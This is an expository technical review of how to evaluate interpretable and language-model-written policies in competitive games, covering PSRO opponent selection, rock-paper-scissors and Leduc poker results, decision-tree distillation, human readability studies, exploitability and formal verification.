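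The team compared four ways of choosing opponents in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, and included four human-written programs. Two of these, COAC and Mayari, had won the two most recent competitions. The table gives win rates in per cent, with draws counting as half a win.

| Opponents during the search | COAC | Mayari | LightRush | WorkRush | Average, human-written | Average, all seven rivals |
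|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Learner's selection | 76 | 66 | 87 | 85 | 78.5 | 72 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 70 | 55 | 84 | 86 | 73.8 | 67 |
| All earlier programs equally | 63 | 64 | 77 | 78 | 70.5 | 63 |
| Latest program only | 48 | 49 | 80 | 75 | 63.0 | 46 |

The four human-written programs played no part in the search or in the choice of each method's entry, which the team made through a tournament among eight of that method's own runs. They are therefore held-out opponents, so the results against them are the more informative half. Local Learner still leads against them, but its advantage over training on only the latest program shrinks from 26 points to 15.5, because the full average also includes matches among the four search methods' own programs.

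### Programs written by a language model

In Code-Space Response Oracles, a method by Hennes and colleagues, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each new program in the PSRO loop. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the current opponents or a summary of their behaviour. In the simplest version, the model writes each program in a single attempt. In the "refined" version, it gets up to ten attempts to improve a program that loses. A third version uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system that produces and tests many variations.

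After 20 rounds, the team tested the results against the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. The table uses the benchmark's usual measures. "Suite exploitability" is the most that any one bot wins from the player in a match.

| Method | Opponents in the prompt | Average return | Suite exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Refined | Code, top five | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
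| Refined | Code, all | 167.7 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Refined | Summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| One attempt | Summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| One attempt | Code, all | 166.6 | 220.9 | −54.3 |
| One attempt | None | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Language model predicts each throw (Gemma 3, 27B) | – | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| PSRO with neural networks | – | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

Without information on opponents, the model's programs earned 135.3 points a match, slightly more than the 130.2 they earned with summaries. But one bot beat them by 614.2 points, compared with 66.7 when they had summaries. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that information about opponents makes no difference.

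Some of the other comparisons are weaker than they look. Hennes and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the most effective version at producing a policy that is hard to exploit, but they ran it only three times, and its figure of 25.2 has an uncertainty of 20.3. The refined versions, at 31.6 and 37.7, may be just as good. The neural version of PSRO is a poor baseline because a player that throws at random would beat it on all three measures. The refined version with the top five opponents scored 122.1, which is probably optimistic because it is the best of 14 variants on these same bots.

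With refinement and source code, showing the model the five opponents with the most weight in the equilibrium worked far better than showing it only those above a minimum weight, which gave an aggregate score of −125.8. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often concentrates on one recent program, so the model writes a narrow reply to it. But the advantage of showing five opponents was large in only one of the four settings they compared, and in another the minimum weight worked slightly better.

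All these scores are for a mixture of programs, so they may not hold for one readable program deployed on its own. Suppose one program wins 200 points from bot A and loses 200 to bot B, and another does the opposite. Choosing between them at random averages zero against both bots, although each program alone has a suite exploitability of 200.

### What the code shows

The team also publishes its best rock-paper-scissors program, which averaged 238.3 points and would have come third among the 43 bots. It runs 32 predictors at once and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the vote. A person can read these rules but could not work out the program's five-hundredth throw in their head.

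Reading the code still reveals problems that the scores don't. One component guesses how the opponent is predicting the program by picking the most accurate of five predictors and looking up its records. For one of the five, the printed code searches under the wrong type of key, so it finds nothing and makes no guess. The other predictors keep voting, so the fault may not show in the results. Comments are less reliable than code, and those in the team's best poker program describe a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, although the program has no such parameter.

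In the rock-paper-scissors program's code, the match history determines every throw except the first and occasional random tie-breaks. Both players can see that history, so an opponent that ran a copy of the program should be able to predict and beat most of its throws. None of the suite's 43 bots was written with this program in mind, so testing against them doesn't measure how much such an opponent would win.

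### A suite of three poker players

For repeated Leduc poker, played in 100-hand matches, the suite has only three opponents. One plays an equilibrium strategy that the algorithm CFR+ computed for a single hand. Another calls whenever it can, and the third folds whenever it can.

| Method | Against equilibrium | Against always-call | Against always-fold | Average | Suite exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
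| AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Refined | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| One attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Equilibrium (CFR+) | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 | 0.0 |

Hennes and colleagues treat AlphaEvolve's 4.4 as competitive with the equilibrium player. But this figure is a very weak bound on true exploitability, because the suite's only strong member plays a fixed strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone. Timbers and colleagues found that such a policy misses most of the reward available against a flawed Leduc player. AlphaEvolve's lead in average return also depends on one opponent, the player who always calls. Without that player, the equilibrium strategy averages 28.7 and AlphaEvolve 18.8.

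An opponent that changes strategy might be more dangerous to the printed poker program than one that doesn't. The program counts how often the opponent has folded, called or raised in each position, starting each count at one, and gives old actions the same weight as recent ones. Suppose the pot holds 4 units, a raise costs 4 and the program's hand is worthless. Its formula treats a bluff as profitable if the estimated chance of a fold is more than half. An opponent could fold to this raise 20 times and then start calling. After 18 calls, the estimate would still be 21/41, or 51%, and the program would bluff again. The test suite includes a player who always folds and one who always calls, but none who switches.

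*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested programs against an even easier set of opponents. A language model wrote and revised policies for a wrestling game over 20 rounds, and the final program beat all four opponents in every reported match. One opponent moved at random, and the other three came from simpler ways of prompting the same kind of model. Even if the four were a random sample of opponents, beating them all would only show, with 95% confidence, that at most 53% of opponents can beat the program. Later programs had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, but those ratings came from matches among the method's own programs.

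### Are public bots held out for a language model?

Hennes and colleagues did not use the 43 bots in the PSRO loop, so the bots are held out by the usual standard. But they date from tournaments in the early 2000s, and people have discussed and copied the winning designs ever since. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include descriptions of the bots or their source code.

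The results suggest that the model already had relevant knowledge. With no information about any opponent, its programs averaged 135 points against the bots, slightly more than the IMPALA network that Lanctot and colleagues trained on 33 of the bots averaged against the other ten. The printed program also resembles the tournament winners in using many predictors and guessing at the opponent's own predictions. However, a model that could simply reproduce Greenberg would lose at most a few points to any bot, whereas this model's programs written without opponent information lost 614 points to one of them.

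Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the training data probably covers strategies for rock-paper-scissors. They argue that the model still has to write a new response to a specific mixture of opponents in every round, which it can't retrieve from memory. This is a fair defence of the method, since using prior knowledge of the game is legitimate, but it leaves open how far the test score generalises. The score should carry over to new bots if the model uses general techniques, but may not if it relies on knowledge of these particular bots.

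A developer can distinguish general skill from exposure to the bots in training data by commissioning new bots after the model's training data ends and keeping them private. The new bots should come from the same families as the old ones and have a similar range of skill. A reference player that has never seen either set, such as a simple frequency counter, shows whether the new bots are harder. If the programs' score drops more than the reference player's, that is a sign of exposure. The developer can also change the game. With five throws and an unfamiliar rule for which beats which, the general techniques still work, but memorised code for the original game doesn't. The developer would have to rewrite the old bots for the new rules and run the whole search again.

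## What test results establish about a deployed interpretable policy

Suppose a small decision tree has scored well against every opponent in its suite, and its developer concludes that it will perform well in use. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The policy that took the test is the one that goes into use.
2. The opponents in the suite resemble those the policy will meet.
3. Opponents will not change how they play in response to the policy.
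4. The score measures the harm that matters.
5. Other conditions, such as the rules, the sensors and the physics, stay the same.

The test score is not evidence for any of these, so each needs separate support.

### Testing one policy and deploying another

A team may test a neural expert thoroughly and then deploy a tree distilled from it, so the results describe a different policy from the one deployed. The usual defence is that the tree nearly always picks the expert's action, but such agreement is a poor guide to score. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled neural policies into trees and into logistic regressions, which turn weighted sums of features into a probability for each action. In LunarLander, a game where a craft has to land softly, a tree copied from one of the experts chose the expert's action in 78.0% of situations but kept only 45.6% of its return. The logistic regression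 agreed with the same expert less often (73.0%) but earned almost twice the expert's return.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER, gives an extreme example of how poorly a copy's agreement with the expert can predict its reward. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is behind a door one cell before the left end, and a slightly smaller reward is at the right end. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left differs from the expert only at the door but earns nothing, while a copy that always walks right differs at almost every step and earns nearly as much as the expert.

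They also prove exactly how much return a copy loses. With V and Q defined as for VIPER's weights, and s_t for the situation the tree reaches at step t,

return(expert) − return(tree) = Σ_t E[V(s_t) − Q(s_t, tree's action)]

Every term depends on the opponents, because they influence both which situations the tree reaches and what each action is worth there. A new opponent changes the loss, and the expert's score against that opponent isn't enough to determine the new loss. The expert's score might drop by 5 points against a new prey while its tree's score drops by 30. Agreement between the tree and the expert, measured against the old opponents, can't rule out such a gap.

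The best approach is to test the tree itself, which usually takes little compute. Milani and colleagues score trees because those are what they want to deploy. If several trees will work together, the developer should test them together because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a deployed tree's teammates may not perform like experts.

The developer also has to test the exact version of the policy that people have inspected. Qian and colleagues print their trees pruned to a depth of three to make them legible, but they published scores only for the full trees.

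### Opponents in the suite and in use

A test suite contains only the opponents that its designers found or thought of, and beating all of them only puts an upper bound on the share of similar opponents that could beat the policy. No test before release can fully remove this limitation, but after release a developer can keep checking whether the opponents the policy meets resemble those in the suite.

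Small trees make it easy to check whether play in use resembles play in the tests. The developer counts how often play reaches each leaf during testing, then repeats the count in use. If a leaf accounted for 2% of decisions in the tests but accounts for 30% in the first week of use, the new opponents are evidently creating situations that the tests hardly covered, and the developer can investigate before many matches are lost. The check will miss an opponent that leads play to familiar leaves and makes the usual action fail there, which the developer can detect only from the scores.

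Opponents may also resemble those in the test suite at first and then change. KataGo, for example, had a strong record against people, but players could beat it once they had learned the ring attack.

Many opponents have little opportunity or reason to adapt to a deployed policy. A driver who meets a particular self-driving car once at a junction will not practise against it. If opponents can face the policy repeatedly, the developer can train test opponents against the frozen policy and report its score at several stages of their training. For example, a predator policy might catch 70% of prey at first, 55% after the prey have practised for 1,000 matches and 20% after 10,000. Those figures would help the developer decide how often to replace the policy, although real opponents may learn faster than the test opponents did.

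### Harms and conditions outside the score

A policy can earn a perfect score and still have a serious fault. In cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, Bastani and colleagues' tree and its neural expert both earned the maximum of 200 points. Points depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height. Neither policy was stable, meaning sure to bring the system back to rest with the pole upright. Similarly, a count of catches in the chase game would not show whether the two predators keep crashing into each other.

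Developers can reduce this problem by listing the harms before testing, then scoring each one separately, but this only works for harms somebody has thought of. Reading the tree may help extend the list, since a reader can notice a strange action that no existing score penalises.

Small physical changes can matter as much as a new opponent. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, the same team found a situation in which their tree could miss the ball with a paddle 8 units long. No such situation existed when the same tree used a paddle 9 units long. A developer can test a range of conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten opponents, five paddle lengths and four ball speeds make 200 cases.

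### Finding weaknesses by reading

Another argument for trusting a readable policy is that people who can follow every decision should be able to find the policy's weaknesses by reading it, without a test suite.

A small tree makes it easy to work out what the policy will do in a given situation. But to find a weakness, a reader also has to know which situations an opponent can bring about. That depends on the rules of the game and every sequence of moves available to the opponent, and the tree contains neither.

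An invented game shows the difference. A predator and a prey stand at opposite corners of a board with two rows and two columns. At each step, both must move to a neighbouring cell, either sideways or vertically. If one moves sideways and the other vertically, they land in the same cell and the predator wins. Otherwise they end up at opposite corners again. The predator starts in the top row and uses this tree:

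```
Is the predator in the top row?
├─ yes: move down
└─ no:  move sideways
```

The table compares the tree with a predator that flips a coin at every step to choose its direction. The figures are the chances of a catch within five steps.

| Prey | Tree | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves sideways | 100% | 96.9% |
| Always moves vertically | 100% | 96.9% |
| Moves at random | 96.9% | 96.9% |
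| **Average of these three** | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Moves vertically once, then always sideways | 0% | 96.9% |

The tree beats the coin on the suite of three, but the prey in the last row always escapes the tree. A careful reader could find that prey here because the board has only four cells. A game with continuous positions and 25 steps has far too many sequences to trace.

### How well people read policies

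Researchers often assume that people understand trees better than networks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) states that human-subject studies have consistently found this, citing Freitas (2014) and Lipton (2017). But *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) attributes to Lipton the point that a compact network can be easier to grasp as a whole than a very deep tree. In its own measurements, trees did better on the time needed to compute an action, but networks could do better on size.

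In the simplest human test, participants see a policy and a situation and name the action the policy would take. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people four such questions about a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's conditions refer to numbered outputs of a neural network, such as "feature 13", which have no stated meaning in the game. Participants could therefore answer correctly by following the branches, without understanding the role of ghosts or pellets. No comparison group saw another kind of policy, so the study can't show whether the tree helped.

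*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people predicted which tasks a team could do next more accurately with the paper's explanations than with a baseline method. Participants had help beyond the policy itself, so the result doesn't show how well people can read a policy on its own.

Someone who can predict an agent's next action may still be unable to predict when it will fail. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests also asking people to predict a longer series of actions or the agent's goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals an agent was pursuing. With two kinds of explanation that focused on the agent's next action, accuracy was 28.7% and 22.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Information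 about the next action evidently did little to help people identify the agent's goal.

An older study came closer to the developer's problem. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check specifications for robots playing capture the flag. Each specification was a set of timed conditions on a robot's path, shown as a formula, indented text or a decision tree. Participants had to judge whether every path that met the conditions would win, whether some could lose, or whether no path could meet the conditions.

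Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "always wins" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did worst on the specifications that allowed a loss, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between the three formats. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

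Checking a policy may be easier than checking a specification, because a specification allows many paths while a deterministic policy picks one action at a time. But the opponents in this study never moved, and a moving opponent makes the task harder.

None of these studies asked people to find an opponent that beats a readable policy. A direct test would be to give one group the tree and another group only recordings of its matches, then ask both to design a prey that escapes. The difference between the two groups' prey scores would measure how much reading the tree helps.

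### What a proof covers

Computers can check a tree more reliably than people can. Bastani and colleagues first checked a local property called robustness in the Atari version of Pong, which has a real opponent. A policy π is ε-robust in situation s if

π(s′) = π(s) for every s′ in which each feature differs from its value in s by at most ε

Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of situations, so the computer only needs to find the nearest leaf with a different action. For a tree with 769 nodes, this took under 2.9 seconds per situation, and the distance to that leaf, ε, ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across five random situations. A leading tool for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

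This property is useful if the position readings are slightly wrong, but it gives little protection against opponents. It guarantees that the action stays the same, even if the action is bad, so a policy that always moves up is robust in every situation. An opponent can also change the situation greatly over several moves.

The team couldn't prove that the Atari tree never loses, because they had no exact model of the game. Instead, they built the simplified version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the player never misses. The tree and the game's rules are both piecewise linear, meaning they follow a linear formula within each of a limited number of regions. The team could therefore write the claim as one logical formula and have a program called Z3 search for a counterexample.

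Their tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in testing, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The neural expert did not have this fault, so it arose in the copying, and the tree's test score didn't reveal it. Fifty games without a loss, the number the team used to score the expert, would not rule out a loss rate of up to 5.8%. The team added a condition at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in those situations, then ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

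Proofs about a policy's behavior depend on the model of the environment they use. For a cart-pole decision tree with just three nodes, Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps in a linear approximation of the physics. The proof doesn't cover later steps or the error in the approximation.

None of these proofs involved an opponent that makes choices, but the method could be extended to one. The developer would replace the wall with a second paddle and require the claim to hold for every legal sequence of returns. A successful proof would cover every opponent in that model, so the developer would no longer need the suite to resemble the opponents in use. But the proof would be harder to obtain, because the number of possible sequences grows with every step. In many games no policy can guarantee a win, so the developer would have to prove something weaker,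 for example that two predators never collide.

Readable programs can be harder to check than trees. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Some programs may still be easy to verify, especially short ones without loops or memory.

### Exact best responses

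Testing against an exact best response also covers every possible opponent. Because the tested policy is fixed, the opponent faces a single-agent problem, which a computer can solve in a small game by working backwards from the last step.

In the game on the two-by-two board, the predator's corner also determines the prey's corner, so there are only four situations. Let C_n(s) be the lowest chance of capture that the prey can achieve from situation s with n steps left. With no steps left, C_0(s) = 0. For longer games,

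C_n(s) = min over the prey's moves of: 1 if the move leads to capture, otherwise C_(n−1)(s′)

where s′ is the next situation. When the predator is in the top row, it moves down. A sideways move by the prey leads to capture, and a vertical move is safe. In the bottom row it is the other way round. The prey always has a safe move, so C_1 is zero in all four situations, and the same reasoning gives C_2 = 0 and so on up to C_5 = 0.

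Each round of the calculation checks two moves in four situations, so five rounds take 40 checks. The result also covers prey that use memory or randomness, because neither can improve on the best move in each situation. The coin-flipping predator guarantees a 96.9% chance of a catch, and no predator can guarantee more, because the prey can flip a coin too. The value of the game is therefore 96.9%, and the tree's exploitability is 96.9 percentage points, even though it averaged 99.0% on the suite.

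The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger games:

| Game | Possible situations |
|---|---|
| One predator and one prey, 10 × 10 board | 10,000 |
| Two predators and two prey, 10 × 10 board | 100 million |
| Two predators and two prey, with positions and velocities in two dimensions and ten values per coordinate | 10^16 |

These numbers depend on the game, so making the tree smaller doesn't reduce them. They grow if the policy has a memory. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that looks at the last ten rounds can face 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, different histories. Hidden information makes the problem harder too, because an opponent that can't see the whole situation has to plan using everything it has observed so far.

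### When opponents can read the policy

If a developer can read a policy, an opponent with a copy can read it too. Lin and colleagues build agents in which a language model reads the source code of the other agent's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using the score and any runtime errors. They chose source code because one agent can't make sense of the raw parameters of another agent's neural network. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who study "open-source games" (NeurIPS 2025), as the first to use language models in this way.

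Two programs can both benefit from reading each other's code. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary players have no reason to cooperate, but two programs can cooperate safely if each first checks that the other will. Lin and colleagues tested their method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging game, so their results are evidence about this benefit and do not measure how well a hostile opponent could exploit a program by reading its code. Hennes and colleagues asked a language model to beat programs whose code it could read, but the scores they report are from play against other opponents.

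An opponent that reads the policy cannot gain more than the policy's exploitability, because no opponent does better than a best response. The coin-flipping predator is about as readable as a policy can be, but reading it gives the prey no advantage as long as the prey can't predict the flips. The prey gains so much from reading the tree because the tree already has a severe weakness. In larger games, reading a policy mainly helps an opponent find such weaknesses faster.

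Keeping the policy's code secret gives limited protection, since an opponent can also find weaknesses by playing against it. The exploiter that beat KataGo, for instance, never read the network's parameters. Secrecy still helps if opponents get only a few matches.

A readable policy can be easier for its developer to repair. Bastani and colleagues fixed their Pong tree by adding one condition and then proved that the fault was gone. But this helps only if the developer finds the weakness before an opponent does. A developer who expects determined opponents should therefore assume that they have the code, and should first run the same kind of search they would, including one with a language model that reads the policy. If the developer finds a serious weakness and can't repair it, the policy's readability is a reason to delay release.

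### What each result supports

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, sorts scores by whether they describe behaviour, the policy or the training data. By the same distinction, a suite average describes behaviour in particular matches, while a proof or an exact best response describes the policy in every situation the model covers.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
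|---|---|---|
| Suite average | An estimate of the policy's mean score against these opponents in these proportions, and a forecast for use if all five premises hold | Claims about the most harmful opponent, new families of opponents or opponents that adapt |
| Suite worst case | At least one opponent can hold the policy to about this score, so its true worst case is no better | The claim that no opponent can do more damage |
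| Failed exploiter search | This search, with its starting point, access and computing, found no serious weakness | The claim that a longer or different search would also fail |
| Exact exploitability | In a two-player zero-sum game, a limit on what any opponent can gain, even one that has read the policy | High scores against weak opponents, or safety under other rules or from harms outside the score |
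| Verified property | The property holds in every situation the proof covers, and against every opponent if the proof allows all legal moves | Other properties, a high score, or anything the model leaves out |
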